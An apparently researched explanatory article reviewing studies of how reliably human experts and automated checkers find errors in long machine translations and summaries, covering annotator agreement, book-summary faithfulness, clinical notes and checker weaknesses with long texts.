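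These readers compared two English texts without checking either against the original, so they could have approved of a fluent mistranslation. The study therefore provides little evidence about faithfulness, but it does show that the AI translations were uneven. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages and 12% of the human ones. A reviewer who happened to sample a good stretch of an AI translation could overrate the rest.

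Cost is one reason such studies stop at excerpts. Each reader received $110 for about four hours' work on one book. At the same pace and pay, having one reader compare two versions of a complete 90,000-word novel, without consulting the original, would take nearly 50 hours and cost about $1,300.

### What a second expert changes

Most agreement studies compare readers who worked separately, so they don't show what one reader would think of another's marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google gave professional translators a text with errors already marked and let them delete or change any mark and add new ones.

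The texts were news translations from WMT's 2023 contest. For Chinese to English, 16 systems translated 247 source segments, and eight annotators judged the translations. For English to German, 13 systems translated 100 segments, and ten annotators judged them. One "system" for each language pair was a human translation. Three annotators first marked each document independently. Then one of them rechecked their own marks, while the other two exchanged theirs. Two of the three also revised marks from automated checkers, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody was told where the earlier marks came from.

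The figures below are percentages of the number of marks the annotators started with:

| Language pair and source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, own | 11% | 8% | 81% | 30% |
| Chinese to English, another annotator's | 25% | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English, automated | 29% | 23% | 48% | 174% |
| English to German, own | 10% | 6% | 83% | 41% |
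| English to German, another annotator's | 21% | 12% | 67% | 55% |
| English to German, automated | 25% | 28% | 48% | 202% |

If a first annotator marked 100 errors in the Chinese-English texts, a second would typically delete 25 and add 59, leaving 134. The first would have found 75 of these, or 56%. The same calculation gives 59% for English to German. These are rough estimates of the share of errors one expert catches, because the second annotator's list probably omits errors that both missed and includes some marks that a third expert would reject.

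When annotators revised their own work, they deleted only about a tenth of their marks but added 30% to 41% more. Disagreement between annotators can't explain these additions, so many of them were probably errors that the annotator had missed the first time. Some annotators may also have felt obliged to find something new on the second pass.

To test whether annotators would trust existing marks too much, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document for each language pair. They chose random stretches of one or two words that none of the three first annotators had marked, and labelled them as major errors. Annotators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The median annotator kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one English-German annotator kept 79%. A few of the random stretches may have contained real errors, but hardly enough to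 explain the 79%.

If one annotator accepts another's marks, the two will agree more without either being more accurate. Riley and colleagues therefore compared lists with no annotator in common, such as one annotator's rechecked list and the list the other two produced together. They scored the overlap in marked text from 0 to 1, giving half credit when annotators marked the same characters but disagreed on severity. For Chinese to English, the score rose from 0.31–0.32 between two first attempts to 0.36–0.37 between two revised lists. For English to German, it rose from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39. Agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, rose from 53–54% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57–58% to 65–66% for English to German.

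These gains suggest that revision improves the marks, but they are modest. Part of the increase in overlap may be due to chance, since longer lists of marks are more likely to overlap and the score does not correct for this. Even after two passes by professionals, most of the disagreement over the exact location of errors remained.

Starting from automated marks also helped. Riley and colleagues treated the lists that people had revised as the best available standard. On nearly every comparison, annotators who started with a checker's marks came closer to that standard than annotators who started without any. They also took 12% less time on Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less on English-to-German.

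But the automated marks helped less than a second person did. Human annotators working alone found 2.7 times as many errors as the checkers. When people revised the checkers' lists, they ended up with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times the checkers' original counts, about the same as one person working from scratch. A second human pass raised the total by about a third. The checkers were based on models that are now several generations old, so newer ones might add more.

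### Differences of interpretation or missed errors?

Lommel and colleagues, who develop MQM, do not see low agreement on small samples as a defect. They argue that a text expresses its author's meaning imperfectly, and that readers interpret it according to their education, culture and experience. One sentence can therefore have several defensible readings, and experts will disagree about whether its translation is wrong. Lommel and colleagues add that trained evaluators agree more on larger samples, so the score for the whole sample is what needs to be reliable.

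The results from WMT's 2020 texts partly support this. Freitag and colleagues' two groups of professionals ranked translation systems similarly, even though their scores for individual segments correlated only moderately (about 0.5, where 1 means that both groups put the segments in the same order). The rankings were similar because many small differences between the groups' scores cancelled out in the averages.

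But annotators differ in harshness even over large samples. In that study, each Chinese-to-English annotator marked errors in about 10,000 translated segments, and the average penalty per segment ranged from 3.5 points for the most lenient annotator to 6.3 for the harshest. This difference matters a great deal when one person decides whether a single translation passes. It has little effect on comparisons between systems when everyone judges the same ones, because a harsh annotator is harsh to all of them.

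In the English-Korean study, agreement was little better for documents than for segments. Alpha was 0.15 for segments in coherent documents and 0.19 for the average scores of those documents, which had about 13 segments each. The comparison is imperfect because alpha also depends on how much items differ in quality, and document averages usually differ less than individual segments. Still, it gives little reason to expect that disagreement will disappear when scores are averaged over a page or two.

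The Google results and Song and colleagues' findings on errors that appeared in two translations both suggest that many disagreements come from missed errors. An annotator who marks an error in one translation but not the same error in another has probably overlooked it. But annotators also deleted a fifth to a quarter of other people's marks, which suggests that some disagreements are real differences of judgment.

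Readers who miss many errors can still report similar totals when the sample is large, so their agreement doesn't show that they were thorough. Suppose a text contains 1,000 errors and each reader has a 57% chance of finding any one of them. Each reader will usually find between 540 and 600 and miss about 430. With the same 57% chance but only ten errors in the sample, one reader might find four and the other eight.

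The two explanations call for different uses of a reviewer's time. If disagreement mostly reflects interpretation, a second reader of the same page mainly adds another opinion, and that reader's time is better used on text no one has read yet. Freitag and colleagues recommend this for comparing translation systems. With a fixed number of judgments, their rankings were more accurate when annotators judged three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they judged longer passages from fewer documents. They estimated that, with one judgment per sentence, a reliable ranking needs about 950 judgments for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

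If readers disagree mostly because each of them misses errors, having one reader check more text gives a more precise estimate of how many errors that reader flags, but it still undercounts the errors present. In that case, adding a second reader helps more. Two readers who each find 57% of errors would together find about 82% if their misses were unrelated, and fewer if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If no second reader is available, the same reader can make a second pass, though the Google annotators added fewer errors to their own lists than to other people's.

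For a long translation, a reviewer can have one reader check the whole sample and a second expert recheck a random part of it. If the second expert accepts 75 of the first reader's 100 marks in that part and adds 59, for a total of 134, the reviewer can raise the error count for the rest of the sample by about a third. For a short text where any serious error matters, such as a contract, it makes more sense for both people to read everything.

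### When readers agree and are wrong

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Castilho's translators judged one sentence about football without seeing the rest of the article. The machine had translated "fired" and "box" without using the Portuguese football terms for a shot and the penalty area. One translator noticed and judged that none of the meaning survived. Two others gave the translation full marks, probably because they did not realise the sentence was about football. A majority vote would have hidden the error, and if the dissenter had also missed the context, agreement would have been perfect.

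Training and guidelines can lead expert readers to agree but miss the same problem if they direct everyone's attention away from it. For example, readers who score only individual segments may all rate a translation as excellent even though the main character's name changes halfway through.

Low agreement is a useful warning because it means at least one reader is missing errors or marking things that others accept. High agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is sound, since all the readers may miss the same errors. Measuring what they all miss requires a text with known errors, such as ones a colleague has planted. The marks planted in the Google study tested whether experts would reject false errors, not whether they would find real ones.

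## People checking long summaries claim by claim

Long summaries need a different approach from translations, because the evidence for a sentence may lie anywhere in the source. Researchers usually split a summary into small statements and have people check each one. This shows how often the statements are false, and a few studies also show how many false statements the checkers miss.

### From one score to many judgments

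*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people evaluate long summaries, is the usual starting point for this work. It surveyed 162 papers about programs that write summaries of 150 words or more. In 73% of the papers, nobody had evaluated the long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers with a human evaluation, 37 asked people to judge each summary as a whole.

Krishna and colleagues compared that practice with a finer one on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. The summaries ran to a little over 200 words, and the sources to between 3,000 and 5,000. In one version, three annotators scored each whole summary for faithfulness. In the other, three annotators judged each clause faithful or not, and the score was the share of clauses that passed. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale:

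| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarizing systems the same way, but the clause judgments gave narrower margins of error. Part of the large drop for the stories may be due to a change of annotators, since the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study. For the biomedical papers, Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of judgments themselves, and the drop was smaller.

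Similar scores can also hide disagreement about where the errors are. If one annotator rejects the third and ninth clauses of a 20-clause summary, and another rejects the fifth and fourteenth, both give it a score of 90%. The spread is zero, but the annotators agree on none of the errors. Clause labels at least make this disagreement visible.

### Checking half the clauses

Judging every clause takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues tested what happens if annotators judge only a random half. They measured the effect with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every possible pair of items:

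τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

The ranking of summaries from half the clauses matched the ranking from all of them with a tau between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. If there are no ties, 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries kept their order. The spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%.

Checking a random half of the claims is useful for judging which summaries are better, but much less useful for finding the errors in one of them. If a summary has 24 claims and three are false, a random half has an 89% chance of including at least one false claim but only an 11% chance of including all three. If only one claim is false, the reviewer has a 50% chance of never reading it.

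Krishna and colleagues warned that partial checking may work poorly on summaries with very few errors. They did not think this mattered for the systems of the time, which made many errors, but it matters more as models improve.

### Pointing readers to the evidence

Software can highlight the passages in a source that seem to match a clause in a summary, which should save the reader from searching. To test this, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses from human-written story summaries by swapping names or adding negations, then mixed them with 50 unchanged clauses. Annotators checked the clauses with no highlights, with highlights from the best available program, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

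The highlights barely changed accuracy, which was 93% without them and 92% with either kind. The program's highlights cut the median time per clause from 116 seconds to 85 for the first five clauses of a summary, but over the whole task annotators were slightly faster without them. By the later clauses, annotators knew the story and remembered where things were.

In a questionnaire, annotators said the highlights helped when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source nearly word for word. A false clause has no supporting passage to highlight, so annotators had to search the rest of the document before they could confidently reject it. Most said they needed to read the whole source anyway.

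The 93% is also one of the few direct measurements of how well people detect errors in long summaries. It probably overstates their ability, because a swapped name or an added "not" is a simpler error than many that models make.

### Readers who already knew the book

Kim and colleagues extended the method to whole books in *FABLES*. They recruited 14 native English speakers who had recently read new books, and bought electronic copies of the 26 books these readers listed. Nearly all were novels from 2023 or early 2024, too recent for summaries of them to be in the models' training data. One was non-fiction, and two were older.

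Five models summarized each book. Three summarized it in pieces of roughly 1,500 words and then merged the partial summaries in pairs. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, could often process the whole book at once. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims that each made sense alone.

The readers labelled every claim, explained their decisions and quoted passages where they could. Each was paid $200 to check the five summaries of a book, or $40 per summary. The work took about 11 hours, which is a little over two hours per summary and roughly five and a half minutes per claim, not counting the time they had already spent reading the book.

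| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Partly supported claims outnumbered unfaithful ones for every model, so the error rate depends heavily on whether partly supported claims count as errors. For Claude 3 Opus, the rate is 2% if they don't count and 9% if every claim that isn't fully faithful counts.

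Readers judged every claim faithful in only four of the 130 summaries. None of the four came from Claude 3 Opus, even though its claims were the most reliable.

For two of the books, another reader who knew the book rechecked 115 claims. The two readers gave the same label to 91% of them. Kappa was 0.62, much higher than in the translation studies. The other 24 books had one reader each, so their results depend on what that person noticed and remembered.

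### Why false claims are hard to refute

Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misreported an event. The rest were mostly about causes, a character's thoughts, or the book as a whole (for example, a claim that a largely linear story was non-linear).

Only 37% of the false claims contradicted something the book states directly. For example, one summary described a brief affair between two people who are married to each other in the book. Another 50% took indirect reasoning to identify as false. In one summary, a mother discovers that someone has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts the culprit. The confrontation never happens, but a reader has to know the rest of the book to be sure of that. A further 7% were matters of opinion, such as whether a character had made any real effort to face his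 past.

The same difficulty affected the automated checkers that Kim and colleagues tried on 723 of the claims. They varied how much of the book the checker could see, and measured F1 on the unfaithful claims:

| Checker | What it saw | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | The claim alone | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The passages that the human reader had quoted | 0.26 |
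| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

The readers' own quotations helped the checker barely more than a keyword search did. A quotation that says "he refused her" settles a claim only for someone who knows who "he" is, as a person who has read the book would. Human reviewers who receive a summary with supporting quotations attached may have the same problem.

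Even the best checker was too unreliable to replace the readers. Of its mistakes, 23% involved information outside the story, 21% were on claims that required common sense and 13% came from confusing characters. The test was easier than real checking because it left out partly supported and unverifiable claims. The results suggested that a checker needs the whole book, not just excerpts. Later checkers do better on some tests.

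### What book summaries leave out

Checking the claims in a summary doesn't show what the summary leaves out, so Kim and colleagues also asked the readers to comment on each summary as a whole. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of summaries by Claude 3 Opus, 65% by GPT-4 and Mixtral, 81% by GPT-4 Turbo and 85% by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries left out key events. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each omitted a crucial character in 23% of their summaries.

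A model's faithfulness did not reliably predict its completeness. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo made about equally faithful claims, but readers complained of omissions much more often in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries. Vagueness can also make a summary seem more faithful, because vague claims are hard to contradict. Readers found 39% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries vague or generic, and that model wrote two of the four summaries that had no faulty claims.

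These percentages reflect only the omissions that readers complained about. The readers had no list of what each summary should contain, so they could overlook a missing subplot if they had forgotten it themselves. One way to address this is to write such a list first. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Lee, Deng and colleagues arrange a book's key information in a three-level hierarchy and test how well a model recalls each level. Their automated scoring agreed with expert judgments more than 90% of the time.

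Readers also noticed that the two models that could take in the most of the book at once gave too much space to its ending and too little to its beginning. This affected at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Each model wrote only about 25 summaries, so these percentages represent around five summaries and two, and the comparison between the models is weak. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which models given long inputs often give too little weight to the middle.

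For four of the five models, material after the end of the story, such as acknowledgements and author biographies, also distorted between 19% and 35% of each model's summaries. One book listed the author's social media accounts at the back, and its summary focused on themes of the digital age that were not in the story.

Given these findings, a reviewer looking for omissions can sample passages separately from the beginning, middle and end of the source. This ensures that the sample includes the parts that models tend to neglect.

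### Newer models

All five models in *FABLES* are obsolete, so its error rates are weak evidence about current summaries. No later study appears to have repeated its design, in which people who already knew the books checked every claim. More recent studies either use shorter texts or rate each summary as a whole.

In 2025, Ding and colleagues tested models on short passages, with summaries of about five sentences. They found that 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, twice the rate for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was 32%. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that upgrading to a newer model has reduced the errors.

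*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models in 2026 on five collections, including one of very long Chinese literary texts. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote it. They ranked the human-written summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher for coherence.

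A half-point difference on a five-point scale can't be converted into a number of false claims. Whole-summary ratings also have the weakness that Krishna and colleagues found, and few crowd workers are likely to know a very long text as well as someone who has read it for pleasure. The study is good evidence that readers still saw a difference, but it doesn't measure how many errors a book summary now contains.

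Long texts still seem to be harder for models. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026), a study of model-written summaries of novels, cites evidence that models' ability to connect information across a long text has not kept up with the amount of text they can take in.

### One false sentence in a good summary

After checking each claim, people still have to combine the verdicts into a decision about the whole summary. Zhang and colleagues found in *Averaging Bias* that human labels often follow the average of language models' sentence verdicts more closely than the minimum, which fails a summary for one false sentence.

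The judge's own mistakes could make the minimum look like a poor match for human labels in this test. A judge that wrongly flags one in ten good sentences would fail 57% of perfectly faithful eight-sentence summaries under the strict rule, but would barely change their averages.

Zhang and colleagues answered this by calculating how often a judge can be wrong before the comparison is no longer valid. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. The models disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences, which was within the limit for every collection.

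They also looked at summaries that people had called faithful although all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences:

| Collection | Average sentences per summary | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
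| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The hand check covered only 78 sentences. In HaluEval, many of the confirmed errors were scraps of web page text, such as navigation links, that had ended up in news summaries. A reader might reasonably ignore those errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people accept a summary when most of it is right, but the same pattern would appear if people rejected a summary for any error they noticed and overlooked some errors. If a reader notices each false sentence half the time, they would accept a summary with one false sentence 50% of the time and a summary with three false sentences 12.5% of the time. Their labels would follow the share of false sentences even though they never knowingly accepted one.

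The two explanations call for different remedies. If readers are lenient, collecting a verdict on each sentence and having a program apply the strict rule is enough. If they overlook errors, this won't be enough, because the program will be working from an incomplete list of errors.

These summaries averaged two to eight sentences, so nobody has shown how the effect changes with length. In a book summary of 24 claims, one false claim is only 4% of the total, which makes it easier for a lenient reader to excuse and for a tired reader to miss.

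### Errors that agreeing readers miss

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested how much careful readers overlook even when they judge every sentence of a summary. They used 96 model-written summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged under 800 words, so everyone could read them in full.

Three freelance annotators marked each sentence faithful or unfaithful, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85. Of the summaries, 63.5% passed.

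Subbiah and colleagues then had the summaries checked in two other ways. Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole. They were unanimous on only 46% of the summaries at first, and discussed the rest until they agreed. Separately, three new annotators judged each summary after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4. The researchers reviewed the errors these annotators reported, discarded the reports that were wrong and merged the results of all three checks. Only 37.5% of the summaries now counted as faithful.

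| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly failed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Three researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Three annotators with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the merged list included everything the first two groups had found. The suggestions helped people find more errors but also led them to see errors that did not exist.

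The annotators who agreed almost perfectly had missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The errors that every method caught tended to be about the main events, while those that some methods missed were often small details or twists of meaning that a reader easily skims over. In one story, a man rejects a woman and his husband then insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. In another, the narrator seems to be hoping for love on Valentine's Day but is luring a woman to her death, and the summary presented the romance as real.

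Even the merged list is probably incomplete. The annotators found 35 unfaithful summaries and the researchers 43, with 24 in common. The formula for two independent readers gives an estimated total of about 63 (35 × 43 ÷ 24), which is probably still too low.

The choice of readers mattered as much as the method. In a preliminary test, groups of four people judged whole summaries. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97% of them. Freelancers from Upwork, a site for longer jobs, passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

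Published studies often leave out the details that would reveal such problems. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of invented content. Only 22 described any quality control, and 27 gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Of those that gave one, 20 reported high agreement and two reported low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it.

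### Real ambiguity is rarer than missed errors

Checkers sometimes disagree because a sentence has more than one reasonable reading. One summary in the collection by Ding and colleagues reported that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

Ding and colleagues classed fewer than 1% of sentences as ambiguous in this way, far fewer than the 9% that depended on outside knowledge. Clear instructions about outside knowledge would therefore settle many more disputes than clearer writing would. The two annotators were graduate students in the field who worked with precise definitions, and the passages were mostly factual. In *FABLES*, 7% of the false claims depended on opinion, which suggests that fiction leaves more room for interpretation.

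### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use language models to draft consultation notes, and the people who check these notes are often qualified to judge which errors matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 combinations of models, prompts and workflows. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences, and the researchers reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Changing the prompts and workflows brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people.

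The omission rate was more than twice the hallucination rate, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have missed the more common problem. Even with a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives 1.47% as the lowest and most favourable figure in a range that runs up to 61.6%. Definitions, models and tasks differ too much between studies for an average to be meaningful. Asgari and colleagues, who reported the 1.47% figure, state that they worked for a company, Tortus AI.

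*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency department visits. The summaries could be accurate, but they were prone to including invented information and omitting clinically relevant details. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Where errors appeared in a summary seemed to depend on their type, and doctors could eventually use this pattern to decide which parts to check most carefully.

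### Reviewers who have not read the source

Like the readers in *FABLES*, some reviewers know the source before they see the summary, so they can notice what is missing. They include doctors checking notes of their own consultations, people checking the minutes of meetings they attended, and lawyers reading summaries of testimony from witnesses they questioned.

Most people who order a summary of a long document do so because they don't have time to read it. Kim and colleagues could rely on people who read novels for pleasure, but nobody reads 400 pages of loan agreements for pleasure. Paying someone to read a 90,000-word book for six and a quarter hours, at the readers' rate of about $18 an hour, would add $114 to the $40 cost of checking one summary. Kim and colleagues could use one reading to check five summaries of the same book, while a working reviewer usually has only one summary to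 check.

A reviewer without that knowledge can still search the source for each claim. This works fairly well for true claims, which have a supporting passage. A search for a false claim finds nothing, and the reviewer has to decide when to stop. Half of the false claims in *FABLES* would also have required piecing together indirect hints, which a search for a name or phrase is unlikely to find.

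The studies also gave people time, and evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers do worse with less of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that when a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A reviewer with ten minutes for a summary of 24 claims has 25 seconds per claim. The readers in *FABLES* took more than five minutes per claim, and they had already read the book.

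## Tests of automated checkers on long texts

A reviewer with ten minutes can instead run an automated checker, which gives a verdict on every claim. The checker needs access to the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared language models that judged text with and without the source document. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a program that passes everything. The best model without the source reached 58.7%, and the worst model with it reached 77.5%. In a related test, access to the source mattered more than the choice of model, as Claude Opus without the source had a lower F1 (0.22) than Gemini with it (0.34).

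A long source is expensive to process and hard to search. Developers have two main ways of dealing with this.

### Claim by claim, or the whole text at once

A claim-by-claim checker works in steps:

1. It splits the output into sentences or smaller claims.
2. For each claim, it searches the source for the few sentences closest in meaning.
3. It adds the neighbouring sentences to each of these, which gives a few short passages.
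4. It scores how well each passage supports the claim and keeps the highest score, because a claim needs support in only one place.
5. It averages the scores of all the claims.

Each judgment involves little text, so a small, cheap model can make it. The reviewer also gets a separate score for every claim. The method typically fails in the search. If the evidence is scattered over several chapters, or is worded very differently from the claim, the model judging the claim never receives it.

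A whole-text checker is a language model that receives the entire source and output and returns a score or a list of errors. It doesn't have to search for evidence, but it does have to process the full source, which for a novel means more than 100,000 tokens. It typically fails by attending unevenly to the text, so which errors it misses can depend on the length of the text and the position of the evidence.

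Developers can also combine the two by giving the model the whole source but only one claim at a time, as the best checker in *FABLES* did. Checking a 24-claim summary of a 120,000-token book this way requires the model to process about 2.9 million tokens, unless the software stores its work on the book and reuses it.

*LongSumEval* (2026) looks for omissions by having a model answer questions about the source using only the summary. Any question the model can't answer points to a possible omission. The paper also tests whether the summary is consistent with the source by reversing the procedure, with questions about the summary and answers from the source.

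The two designs were about equally accurate when Wan and colleagues compared them on eight collections of long summaries with human labels. GPT-4o averaged 64.1% balanced accuracy when given the full source, and 63.3% when it compared each summary sentence with one document or section at a time and kept the highest score. MiniCheck, a much smaller model built for checking, also averaged 63.3% with the second method, but 59.6% when the software cut the source into fixed-length pieces instead of dividing it by document or section.

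### Changes in wording and in the search

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested how stable claim-by-claim checking is. The researchers ran six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o then changed each summary in seven ways that should not affect its faithfulness, such as paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms, or turning statements into equivalent negatives (as "the door was open" becomes "the door was not closed").

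A reliable checker would score both versions about the same, but all six scored them at least somewhat differently. UniEval handled the negatives poorly in all three collections. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it also handled negatives poorly in legal text.

AlignScore's scores also depended on how much of the source it compared with each summary sentence. For legal summaries, the average was 0.36 when it used single sentences from the judgment, and 0.64 for the same summaries when it included two neighbouring sentences on either side. For summaries of the science fiction stories, the wider passages raised the average from 0.10 to only 0.24. With a pass mark of 0.5, AlignScore would therefore fail more than half of these summaries, which experts had written.

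Broad claims were also a problem. Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar each claim was to the source as a whole, because a claim that slightly resembles many sentences usually condenses a lot of material. Such claims tended to get lower scores in the stories and legal judgments, but often got higher scores in the computer science collection, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point.

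The study had no human verdicts on the summaries, so it measured the checkers' stability, not their accuracy. A checker that gave every text the same score would have done perfectly. Some of GPT-4o's rewrites may also have introduced errors, although an automated check found the rewrites mostly faithful to the originals.

### Longer texts and different orders

Whole-text checkers avoid the search but work less well on long texts. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu asked language models to list MQM errors in machine translations. They presented the same material as single segments, whole documents, and groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, counting source and translation together. Ideally the number of errors would not depend on how the text was divided, but the models flagged far fewer in the longer portions.

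The totals below are rough estimates made by multiplying the reported running times by the number of errors flagged per second. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that the checker put in the same order as human experts.

| Checker and method | Errors flagged, one document at a time | Errors flagged, five at a time | Ranking accuracy, one | Ranking accuracy, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
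| Qwen2.5-32B, all sentences at once | 64,000 | 23,000 | 72% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, sentence by sentence | 120,000 | 116,000 | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all sentences at once | 73,000 | 37,000 | 82% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3, sentence by sentence | 148,000 | 142,000 | 85% | 87% |

One likely reason is that models rarely write long replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it checked a whole document at once, but totaled about 1,000 when it checked the same document in separate segments. In a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens.

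The sentence-by-sentence method in the table largely solves the problem. The model receives the full source and translation, but each request asks about only one sentence. This method took between 2 and 4.5 times as long, and it can't catch a source sentence that the translator skipped entirely. Domhan and Zhu therefore prefer to train the checker on human error marks in texts of various lengths, where that is possible. The GPT-4o version they trained this way flagged fewer errors on short texts than the other methods but ranked systems well at every length, so a checker that flags more errors is not necessarily better.

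All these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long texts better. Still, 2,713 tokens is only a few pages. Anyone who runs a checker on a whole book should test whether its error count changes when the book is checked chapter by chapter. Otherwise, comparing one translator's chapter with another's complete book could favour the book simply because it is longer.

The order of the source material can also change a verdict. Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents behind each summary, putting the most relevant ones at the beginning, middle or end. In a collection of news articles with no natural order, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy ranged from 52.2% to 60.0%. That collection had only 90 summaries, so a few changed verdicts could account for much of the gap. In a larger news collection, also without a natural order, the largest change was 2.4 points. Wan and colleagues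 recommend judging each document separately and keeping the highest score, which makes order irrelevant. But this method can miss support for a claim that needs evidence from two documents together.

### True statements in a misleading order

Checking claims separately also has a limit that better search or a better model cannot remove. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, showed this with MontageLie, a test with 1,303 source texts and faithful and misleading accounts of each. Every statement in a misleading account is true, but the order suggests a false story. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

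The measure was AUC, the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen faithful text a higher score than a randomly chosen misleading one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Checker | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o mini | Single facts | 50.5% |
| SummaC (two versions) | Single sentences | 51.6% and 55.9% |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.2% |
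| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Single facts and their order | 65.3% |

FactScore must fail here because it ignores the order of claims. It checks each claim against the source and averages the verdicts, so two texts with the same claims in different orders get the same score. The strict rule that takes the lowest verdict also ignores order. Even a checker that judged every claim perfectly would score both texts 100%, and its AUC would be exactly 50%. Sentence-level checkers can do slightly better because one sentence may give the order of two events with a word such as "then".

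The remedy is to treat the order of events as a claim to check. "The violence came after the outing" is one such claim, and it is false. Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore separates events from lasting facts, checks each one, and then compares the order of the events in the two texts. If a text has ten true events and 9 of their 45 pairs are in the wrong order, the events score 0.8 instead of 1. DoveScore's AUC was almost 15 points higher than FactScore's with the same underlying model, but only one point higher than the whole-text checker's.

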